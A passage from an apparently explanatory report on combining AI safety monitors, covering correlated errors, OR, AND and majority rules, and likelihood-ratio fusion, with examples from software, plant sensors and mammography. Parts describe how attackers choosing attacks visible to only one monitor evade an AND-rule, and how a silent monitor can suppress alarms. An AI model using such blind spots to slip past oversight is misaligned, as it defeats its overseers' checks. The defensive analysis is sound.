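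Shared misses do the most damage to an OR-rule, which would catch 85% of the harmful cases instead of the 92% expected if the monitors' errors were independent. Shared false alarms slightly help that rule, because two flags on one case make only one alarm. For an AND-rule, overlap on harmful cases raises the catch rate from 48% to 55%, but overlap on harmless ones raises false alarms from 10 a day to 300. That would fill the review team's capacity, though an operator who had multiplied the two false-alarm rates would have expected the team to be nearly idle.

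To check whether such a pattern could be luck, the operator can multiply the number of cases by the square of the correlation. For independent monitors, the result exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20. For the 200 harmful cases it is about 26, so luck is a poor explanation. With 20 harmful cases in the same proportions it would be 2.6, and the operator couldn't tell whether the pattern was luck. Failing to find a correlation in a small set is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

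These measurements require running both monitors on the same cases. If B normally runs only on what A flags, the bottom row of each table stays empty until the operator runs B on a sample of the cases A didn't flag.

With three or more monitors, knowing how far each pair's errors overlap doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same case. If three monitors each miss half of all harmful cases, and no two monitors' misses are correlated, the share that all three miss can still be anything from zero to a quarter. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and gives a real example. All 67 language models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true figure is 3.0% to 8.1%,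 but the prediction still falls below it. Counting the cases that every monitor misses is therefore safer than estimating their number from pairs.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers first tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

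In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs. Students at two American universities wrote the programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

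Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. The equivalent for monitors would be a kind of case that is hard to judge, whoever built the monitor.

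Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In their original conclusion, they had cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and said that voting could still work but might be less reliable than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the same specification, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle around three points. These correlated errors made voting less effective, but it still helped. A single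 program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131.

Where failures are extremely rare, an experiment cannot establish whether monitors fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test could show that separately written versions of life-critical software fail independently. The sample-size arithmetic above supports this, since joint failures are rarer than single ones and need still larger samples.

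### Shared errors among language models

Language models often learn from similar text by similar methods, so there is reason to expect their errors to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

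These percentages don't carry over directly to monitors. Two monitors that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong together. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use a measure closer to this, which subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions.) They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the number they share can fall even as the proportion they share rises.

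Correlation limits what an operator gains by adding more monitors. For n monitors with an average error correlation of ρ, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate the equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The right answer for each item was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The nine models' majority vote was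 right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

### Which differences reduce the overlap

Using models from different developers is the best-supported way to reduce shared errors, though the benefit is limited. Apollo Research found that scoring errors had correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its best combinations always included models from more than one company. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The choice of models affected the benefit of voting much more than the programming language or prompt style did. Groups of five programs achieved only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

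Choosing monitors from different model families may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same factual claims, and trained probes on each model's activations to judge them too. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the joint error comes from the product of the two error rates, p₁p₂, which doesn't change when the correlation falls. A more accurate second monitor may therefore help more than one that differs more from the first.

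Models sold under different brands may be the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

The evidence on method is mixed. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced both models' written answers with probes, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. This comparison doesn't test pairing a probe with a written answer. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier and got better results.

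The only direct test of whether separate training data reduces the overlap in errors is narrow. Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the same dataset. The correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and not at all for the other, and the share of joint errors stayed the same. Training on data from unrelated sources might reduce the overlap more.

None of these experiments varied what the monitors could see. A monitor that reads only an agent's commands would plausibly miss different cases from one that reads the full transcript, but an operator would have to measure that on its own traffic. Any pair is worth measuring, because Gorbett and colleagues found joint error rates from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset. That range is far wider than the gap between same-family and mixed pairs.

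## OR-rules, AND-rules and majority votes

An operator that knows each monitor's two rates can calculate how a combination would perform. The calculation is simplest if the monitors are conditionally independent. Real monitors usually aren't, so results that assume independence need correcting, but they show the direction and rough size of each rule's effect.

### The formulas, applied to A, B and C

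Under an OR-rule, a harmful case escapes only if every monitor misses it. If the monitors are independent, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates, so the rule's catch rate is:

OR-rule: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the monitors' catch rates. Putting in their false-alarm rates instead gives the rule's false-alarm rate, and the same goes for the other formulas. An AND-rule needs a flag from every monitor:

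AND-rule: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For a k-of-n rule, one adds up the probabilities of all the patterns with at least k flags. With two out of three, this comes to:

two-out-of-three rule: p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The first three terms count a case with three flags three times, so the last term subtracts two of those counts. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive these formulas for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. Engineers use the same rules to combine readings from sensor networks (*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, 2025).

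Monitors A, B and C miss 20%, 40% and 50% of harmful cases. The OR-rule therefore misses 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4% and catches 96%. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 6.9%. The AND-rule catches 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0005%. The two-out-of-three rule catches 0.48 + 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.48 = 70%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.109%.

| Rule | Harmful cases flagged, of 10 | False alarms a day | Precision | Harmful cases read with 300 reviews |
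|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 9.6 | about 6,890 | 0.14% | 0.4 |
| Two out of three | 7.0 | about 109 | 6% | 7.0 |
| AND | 2.4 | 0.5 | 83% | 2.4 |

The OR-rule flags the largest number of harmful cases, but reviewers who pick 300 of its 6,900 alarms at random read only about 4% of the harmful cases. They would do better with A alone, which gave them 2.4 harmful cases a day. Most of the false alarms come from C, which would raise about 5,000 by itself, and the OR-rule passes all of them on to reviewers.

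The AND-rule, by contrast, raises too few alarms. Reviewers get about three a day and have almost nothing to do, while more than seven harmful cases go unread. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the alarms fit easily within the review budget, and reviewers read seven harmful cases.

An operator can also mix the rules. Requiring a flag from A and from at least one of the other two would catch 64% with about 60 false alarms a day. Böttcher and colleagues wrote a program that tries all 256 ways to turn three yes-or-no results into one and keeps those on the upper edge of the ROC plot. For three COVID-19 antigen tests, one of the best rules was to count a person as infected if the most specific test was positive or both of the others were.

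### How far the independence assumption can mislead

*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits for a pair of tests, which apply to two monitors however much their errors overlap. An OR-rule's false-alarm rate is never more than the sum of the two monitors' false-alarm rates, and an AND-rule's catch rate is never less than the sum of their catch rates minus 1.

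The OR-rule's false-alarm rate for A, B and C together is at most 7%, by the first limit, and at least 5%, because C alone reaches that. So the estimate of 6.9% can't be badly wrong. An AND-rule's false-alarm rate is much less certain. For A and B, it could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, or 0 to 1,000 false alarms a day. Assuming independence gives 10 a day, while the invented test results above gave 300.

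That overlap also weakens the two-out-of-three rule. If A and B share 300 false alarms a day and C's errors are independent of theirs, the rule raises about 370 false alarms instead of 109. It still catches 70% of harmful cases, but the alarms exceed the review budget, so reviewers read 5.6 harmful cases a day instead of 7.

Overlapping false alarms can make an AND-rule less precise than one of its members. Suppose A and B flagged the same 1,000 harmless cases. Requiring both flags would remove none of A's false alarms but would cut the catch rate from 80% to 60% or less. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) notes that AND-rules usually raise precision, but may not when tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between sick and healthy people.

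### Parallel and serial testing

Doctors have long combined tests in these ways. Fanshawe and colleagues list the names "believe the positive" for the OR-rule and "believe the negative" for the AND-rule. Medical papers also use the terms "parallel" and "serial" testing, but in two senses. In some papers, "parallel" means OR and "serial" means AND. Böttcher and colleagues use the terms for the order of testing. Parallel tests all run at once, while in serial testing the first result determines whether the second test is necessary.

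In the second sense, the order affects how many checks are needed but not the combined verdict. If A runs first, B checks only the 1,008 cases that A flagged under an AND-rule, but the 98,992 that A didn't flag under an OR-rule. When harmful cases are rare, running the monitors in series saves nearly half of the checks under an AND-rule and only about 0.5% under an OR-rule.

*Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* shows the trade-off in tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, among pregnant women in Colombia. The researchers used the results of four rapid tests to calculate how pairs of them would have performed. With an OR-rule, the pairs caught 92.4% to 98.7% of infections and gave false alarms for 0.4% to 2.5% of uninfected women. With an AND-rule, they caught 86.1% to 96.2% of infections and gave false alarms for at most 0.3% of uninfected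 women.

Böttcher and colleagues conclude that for a rare condition, an AND-rule in series uses the fewest tests and gives the best precision. They assume that each test's threshold is fixed, but the operator of an AI monitor can often change it.

### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

An operator with 300 reviews would raise the thresholds under an OR-rule and could lower them under an AND-rule. It is fairer to give each rule the same false-alarm rate of 0.3%, about 300 false alarms a day, and then compare how much each one catches.

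In this example, two equally good monitors give harmless cases an average score of 0 and harmful cases an average score of 2. Within each group, each monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the two monitors' scores are independent.

With one monitor, the threshold has to be 2.75, because 0.3% of harmless cases score higher than that. A harmful case then raises an alarm only if it scores more than 0.75 above the average for harmful cases, which happens 23% of the time.

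Under an OR-rule, the two monitors share the permitted false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of q, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − q)², and setting this to 0.3% gives q = 0.15%. Each monitor's threshold rises to 2.97, where it catches only 16.7% of harmful cases. Together they catch 1 − 0.833² = 31%.

If each monitor flags a fraction q of harmless cases, an AND-rule flags q² of them, so q can be as high as 5.5%. The threshold falls to 1.60, which is below the average harmful score. Each monitor then catches 65.5% of harmful cases, and the AND-rule catches 0.655² = 43%.

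So the AND-rule, which looked worst with fixed thresholds, does best here, because two moderately high scores are common in harmful cases but rare in harmless ones. The OR-rule requires one extreme score, which most harmful cases don't have.

The gain depends on the two monitors being independent. If they always gave identical scores, both rules would catch the same 23% as one monitor. Squaring 5.5% could also badly underestimate how many harmless cases both monitors flag, so an operator should set the two thresholds by counting those cases. If the two verdicts had a correlation of 0.29, as A's and B's did on harmless cases, both monitors would flag about 1.8% of harmless cases, or six times the budget.

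### When each monitor sees only some attacks

The result reverses if the monitors are specialists. Suppose half of the attacks can be detected only by the first monitor and half only by the second. The monitor that cannot detect an attack scores it like a harmless case. The thresholds stay the same because nothing has changed for harmless traffic.

The OR-rule now catches an attack if the monitor that sees it flags it (16.7%) or the other monitor flags it by chance (0.15%), for a total of about 17%. The AND-rule requires both monitors to flag the attack, so it catches 0.655 × 0.055, or about 4%.

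| Rule, at a 0.3% false-alarm rate | Threshold | Both monitors see every attack | Each attack is visible to one monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.75 | 23% | 12% |
| OR | 2.97 | 31% | 17% |
| AND | 1.60 | 43% | 4% |

An AND-rule suits monitors that check for the same problem and make independent random errors. Two language models that each read the full transcript and judge the same question might come close to this. An OR-rule suits specialists, such as one monitor for leaked passwords and another for deleted files. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of separate tests for influenza A and influenza B. Someone with influenza A should test negative for B, so requiring both tests to be positive would make no sense.

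With three monitors, a majority vote is a compromise between the OR-rule and the AND-rule. The next table uses equally good monitors of the same type as before and the same combined false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate of each monitor | All three see the attack | Two see it | One sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.1% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Two out of three | 3.2% | 59% | 33% | 4% |
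| AND | 14% | 56% | 10% | 2% |

The two-out-of-three rule does slightly better than the AND-rule even when no monitor is blind, and much better when one is, but it fails when two are blind.

Statisticians face the same choice when they combine several tests of one hypothesis. Each test gives a p-value, which corresponds to the share of harmless cases that score at least as high as the case under review. Acting on the smallest p-value is an OR-rule, while drug regulators who require two successful trials apply an AND-rule. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that the two rules are mirror images. For monitors, this means that raising an alarm if any monitor objects is the same as clearing a case only if all of them approve.

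*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) starts from Birnbaum's 1954 result that any rule whose combined score never falls when one test gives stronger evidence of a problem is optimal against some pattern of evidence. The operator therefore needs some idea of how attacks affect the monitors' scores to choose a rule. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are sceptical of using the smallest p-value, because it is exactly optimal only under odd conditions, where one test gives a strong signal and the others behave as if nothing were wrong but never give a stronger one. Specialist monitors come fairly close to meeting these conditions. When scores are normally distributed and all respond to the same thing, adding them works better than an OR-rule or an AND-rule.

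### When attackers choose the kind of attack

Real attacks are likely to be a mixture of those visible to both monitors and those visible to only one. If 90% are visible to both, the AND-rule catches 39% of attacks and the OR-rule 29%. The AND-rule catches more until about 48% of attacks are visible to only one monitor.

This comparison assumes that the mixture stays the same. That may be roughly true of accidents, such as an agent misunderstanding an instruction. But someone trying to cause harm can change tactics, and then the average over past attacks matters less than the catch rate on the kind of attack the rule handles worst. In the two-monitor example, that rate is 4% for the AND-rule and 17% for the OR-rule. For a single monitor it is 0.3%, because half of the attacks look harmless to it.

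The operator may not notice the change. Under an AND-rule, an attack that only one monitor flags never reaches a reviewer, so judging by the record of confirmed attacks, both monitors will still appear to flag nearly every attack. Reading a sample of the cases on which the monitors disagree would help correct that impression.

If attackers can choose which kind of attack to use, the operator also has a reason to divide the false alarms unequally. Suppose the first monitor is a stronger specialist, and the attacks it covers score 3 on average instead of 2. With a false-alarm rate of 0.15% for each monitor, the OR-rule catches 51% of the attacks that the first monitor covers and 17% of those that the second covers. If the operator gives the first monitor 0.02% and the second 0.28%, the rule catches about 29% and 22%. That lowers the average but raises the worst case from 17% to 22%. This reasoning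 assumes that both kinds of attack do equal damage. If one is much worse, the operator should accept a lower catch rate on the other.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

Process plants use the same rules for automatic shutdowns. A vessel may have two or three pressure sensors, and the safety system triggers a shutdown when enough of them detect a dangerous pressure. Engineers write "1-out-of-2" for an OR-rule with two sensors, "2-out-of-2" for an AND-rule and "2-out-of-3" for a majority vote.

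Engineers usually measure a plant safety system's missed dangers by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't respond when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand derive approximate formulas for PFD in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A sensor can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate of λ and technicians test every sensor at intervals of T, the chance that a given sensor has failed by time t after a test is about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval.

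A 1-out-of-2 system fails only if both sensors have failed, which has a probability of (λt)² at time t and (λT)²/3 on average. A 2-out-of-2 system fails if either sensor has failed, so its average probability of failure is λT. A 2-out-of-3 system fails if any two sensors have failed, and because there are three such pairs, it is three times as likely to fail as a 1-out-of-2 system.

In this field, a false alarm is a spurious trip, meaning that the system shuts the plant down when there is no danger. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) derives the rates by applying the same logic in reverse. If any one sensor can shut the plant down, a single faulty sensor can cause a spurious trip. The example below assumes that λT is 0.02, each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years, and a repair takes three days.

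| System | Failure on demand | With λT = 0.02 | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.01 | once in 10 years |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | once in 5 years |
| 2-out-of-2 | λT | 0.02 | once in about 6,000 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λT)² | 0.0004 | once in about 2,000 years |

On these figures, a 2-out-of-3 vote is 25 times less likely than a single sensor to miss a real danger, and it almost never shuts the plant down by mistake.

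However, these figures assume that sensors fail independently. Several sensors may freeze on the same cold night, or a technician may calibrate all of them wrongly. Engineers call these *common-cause failures* and often describe them with one number, β, the share of a sensor's failures that also affect the others. They add about βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand, which is 0.001 when λT = 0.02 and β = 10%. The 1-out-of-2 system's probability is only 0.00013 without them, so common causes account for nearly nine-tenths of its total. They also remove most of its advantage over the 2-out-of-3 system, since both now fail about once in 1,000 demands or slightly more often.

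Shared causes affect the rate of spurious trips just as much. If one false signal in ten has a cause that affects all sensors, both the 2-out-of-2 and the 2-out-of-3 system will trip spuriously about once a century instead of once in thousands of years.

Measured values of β suggest that engineers have been too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Based on the failures found, it recommends a β of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves the value rose from 5% to 12%, which would make a 1-out-of-2 pair in the example above about twice as likely to fail. The values of β varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so an average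 may be a poor guide to any one plant.

The formulas don't carry over directly to AI monitors. A sensor works until it breaks, and then a technician repairs it, but an AI monitor can misjudge a case while running normally. The comparison is closer for outages. Two monitors that run on the same server, or call the same language model, will fail at the same time if that server or model goes down. The operator also has to decide how the software treats a missing verdict. Under an AND-rule, if one monitor stops responding and the software counts that as "not suspicious", there will be no alarms. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the other two monitors can still raise an alarm if they both flag the case.

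Spurious trips do harm beyond lost production. Ye warns that operators who stop trusting a safety system may bypass it, and that each unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, add that trips stress equipment. An AI operator that lets monitors block actions automatically should expect similar pressure from users to switch them off.

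### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening shows how OR-rules perform when real errors overlap. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and fewer than one examination in 100 involves a cancer. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 examinations in the Netherlands for two years. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read each examination and gave a joint opinion.

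| Readers and rule | Cancers caught | Women referred for further tests |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 63.9% | 1.24% |
| Two radiologists, who discuss disagreements | 68.6% | 1.36% |
| Two radiologists, referral if either asks | 68.8% | 1.39% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, referral if any ask | 75.2% | 1.96% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, referral if any ask | 76.9% | 2.04% |

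If two radiologists who each catch 63.9% of cancers made independent errors, an OR-rule would catch 87%. It actually caught 68.8%, partly because the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, although the aim was to decide before looking. The total also includes cancers that women discovered between screenings, some of which may not have been visible on the mammogram, so extra readers couldn't have caught them. Adding monitors similarly can't catch an attack that leaves no trace in what they read.

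Under an OR-rule, adding the radiographers to the first radiologist caught more additional cancers than adding a second radiologist did, but it also produced more false alarms per cancer found. About one in nine of the extra referrals turned out to be cancer with the radiographers, compared with about one in four with the second radiologist.

The clinics reduced the number of referrals by having two radiologists look again at the 713 examinations that only the radiographers had flagged, before referring anyone. The radiologists referred 122 of these women, of whom 36 had cancer. Of the 591 women they did not refer, 28 had cancers that referring all 713 would have caught.

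### AI as a second or third reader

In Norway, an examination goes to a consensus meeting if either radiologist marks it as suspicious. The meeting then decides whether to recall the woman, much as a review team decides what to do with cases flagged by an OR-rule. An AND-rule at this stage would miss many cancers, since earlier Norwegian work had found that 23% of the cancers detected by screening were flagged by only one of the two radiologists.

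Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, calculated what would have happened to 122,969 past examinations if an AI system had replaced one of the two radiologists. With two radiologists, who each flagged 5.8% on average, 8.8% of examinations went to consensus. With one radiologist and an AI system set to flag the same 5.8%, the share rose to 10.4%. When the AI system flagged 10.1%, the share was 14.2%.

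The first increase comes entirely from lower overlap. Two radiologists who each flag 5.8% of examinations and together flag 8.8% must both flag about 2.8%, while the radiologist and the AI system both flagged only about 1.2%. An OR-rule therefore produces more alarms when the second reader's flags overlap less with the first's, even if the second reader flags no more cases than the reader it replaces. Using the AI system would have halved the number of initial readings but added about 1,900 examinations to be discussed at the meetings.

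It is uncertain whether those discussions would have found more cancers. Larsen and colleagues could count only the women whom the clinics had actually recalled, and on that basis detection fell slightly, from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000. But the extra cases included some women who were diagnosed later, and if the discussions had identified all of those cancers, detection would have risen to 6.5 per 1,000.

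Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried the combination in practice in Germany. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI system's result. An examination then went to the consensus meeting if either radiologist had flagged it or the AI system had given it the highest risk score.

| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI |
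|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to consensus | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Precision of those cases | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The AI system added 861 cases to the meetings' workload, and ten of them were cancers. It seems to have been better at finding some types of cancer than others. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI system found were of a type that tends to grow slowly, while four of the 13 cancers it missed were "triple-negative", an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to require the AI system's agreement before recalling a woman. The study can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because it counted only cancers found during screening.

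In breast cancer screening, results depend heavily on the AI system's threshold and on whether anyone checks its flags. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) compares 13 studies. In a Swedish trial that added AI as a third reader, followed by a consensus meeting, detection rose from 4.50 to 4.84 per 1,000 women, while recalls rose only from 2.93% to 3.1%. A simulation from Munich recalled every woman flagged by either the AI system or one radiologist. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, recalls could have risen from 13.36% to as much as 25.45% without detecting any more cancers. A Turkish simulation using the same OR-rule found more cancers with slightly fewer recalls than ordinary double reading, but the researchers chose the threshold on the same data they used to test it.

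## Adding up weighted verdicts or scores

An OR-rule, an AND-rule and a majority vote count flags but ignore which monitors raised them, although a flag from A is much better evidence of harm than a flag from C. An operator that knows each monitor's rates can rank every combination of verdicts from most to least suspicious and send reviewers as many cases from the top of the list as they can read.

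### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The ranking uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a set of verdicts is for a harmful case than for a harmless one. Writing x for the verdicts:

Λ(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

Monitor A flags 80% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag from A is 80.

The statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *The Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that for a given false-alarm rate, no rule catches more than one that ranks cases this way:

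raise an alarm if Λ(x) > t

The operator sets t as low as the permitted false-alarm rate allows. If flagging every case with a ratio of exactly t would exceed that rate, the rule flags a random share of them.

The likelihood ratio of a combination of verdicts is the share of harmful cases that show it divided by the share of harmless cases that show it. The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that has the same false-alarm rate. The other rule must leave out some combinations with ratios of at least t and include others with ratios of at most t. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, the two groups account for the same share of harmless cases, so the swap cannot catch more harmful cases and usually catches fewer.

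The lemma doesn't determine what the false-alarm rate should be. Neyman and Pearson compare choosing it to Laplace's problem of how many judges in a court should have to vote for conviction. They leave it to the investigator to balance the risk of convicting the innocent against that of acquitting the guilty.

Laplace's court uses a k-of-n rule, and the lemma shows when such a rule is the best one. Suppose n monitors make independent errors and all have the same catch rate c and false-alarm rate f. If k of them flag a case, its likelihood ratio is:

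Λ = (c/f)ᵏ × ((1 − c)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The ratio depends only on the number of flags and, if c is greater than f, rises with each extra flag. The best rule is therefore to require at least k flags, with k as low as the budget allows. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) derive this result for sensors in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*. The AND-rule is best for a very tight budget and the OR-rule for a generous one.

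When the monitors differ, there are many more rules to consider. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) shows that if the monitors' errors are independent, an extra flag should never cancel an alarm. That still leaves 168 possible rules for four monitors and 7,581 for five. Sorting the combinations of flags by likelihood ratio avoids a search through these rules.

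### The Chair–Varshney rule

If the monitors are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio for a set of verdicts is the product of the ratios for each verdict. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the rule that Chair and Varshney (1986) published in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. Each monitor adds one of two numbers to the total:

if it flags the case: ln(catch rate / false-alarm rate)

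if it stays silent: ln((1 − catch rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate))

| Monitor | A flag adds | Silence adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.38 | −1.60 |
| B | 4.09 | −0.91 |
| C | 2.30 | −0.64 |

A monitor not flagging a case is also evidence. Monitor A misses only 20% of harmful cases, so the odds of harm fall about fivefold when it doesn't flag a case, whereas they only halve when C doesn't. A monitor that did not run on a case should add zero, rather than the value it adds when it runs and doesn't flag the case.

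Three monitors can produce eight combinations of verdicts. Sorted by their totals, they are:

| Monitors that flag | Total | Likelihood ratio | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Running false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10.8 | 48,000 | 24% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| A and B | 7.8 | 2,526 | 24% | 0.0095% | 0.010% |
| A and C | 5.8 | 323 | 16% | 0.0495% | 0.060% |
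| B and C | 4.8 | 121 | 6% | 0.0495% | 0.109% |
| A alone | 2.8 | 17 | 16% | 0.94% | 1.05% |
| B alone | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6% | 0.94% | 1.99% |
| C alone | −0.2 | 0.8 | 4% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| None | −3.1 | 0.04 | 4% | 93.1% | 100% |

The AND-rule flags only the first row, the two-out-of-three rule flags the first four and the OR-rule flags the first seven. Each is therefore the best possible rule for its own false-alarm rate, but only the two-out-of-three rule has a rate near the 0.3% that reviewers can handle.

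That rule has a false-alarm rate of only 0.109% and catches 70% of harmful cases. Reviewing every case in the next row, those that only A flags, would add another 0.94%, so the operator can review about a fifth of them. Picking that fifth at random raises the false-alarm rate to 0.3% and the catch rate to 73%. The gain is small because reviewers would read about 590 harmless cases from this row for each harmful one.

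The row for C alone has a likelihood ratio below 1. A case that C flags and the other two clear is slightly less likely to be harmful than a case picked at random from all traffic, because the evidence from A and B clearing it is stronger than the evidence from C flagging it. The OR-rule sends about 4,900 of these cases to reviewers every day.

An operator that can judge how bad each kind of error is can set the alarm threshold without a fixed budget. In Viswanathan and Varshney's version of the rule, the threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad the two errors are. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which is roughly what Kramár and colleagues' weights imply at this base rate, an alarm is worthwhile when the total exceeds ln(9,999/1,000), or 2.3. Reviewers should then read every case that A alone flags but none that B alone flags. That comes to more than 1,000 alarms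 a day, so an operator with those priorities has a reason to hire more reviewers.

### Errors in the rates, and errors that overlap

The rule depends on numbers that operators often know only roughly. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that each detector's rates are often unavailable, and proposes estimating them by counting how often the detector agrees with the combined decision of the others. This is risky when monitors share blind spots, because the method would count their shared mistakes as correct decisions.

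Uncertainty about a monitor's catch rate affects the value of its silence more than the value of its flag. Suppose A's catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, the interval for Claude Code's auto mode on its 52 test cases. A flag from A would then add between 4.2 and 4.5, a small difference, but its silence would add between −1.2 and −2.4. The likelihood ratio when only B and C flag a case could therefore be anywhere from about 55 to 182, though in this example the order of the list stays the same across the whole range. The false-alarm rate has a large effect on the value of a flag, but there is enough ordinary traffic to measure it well.

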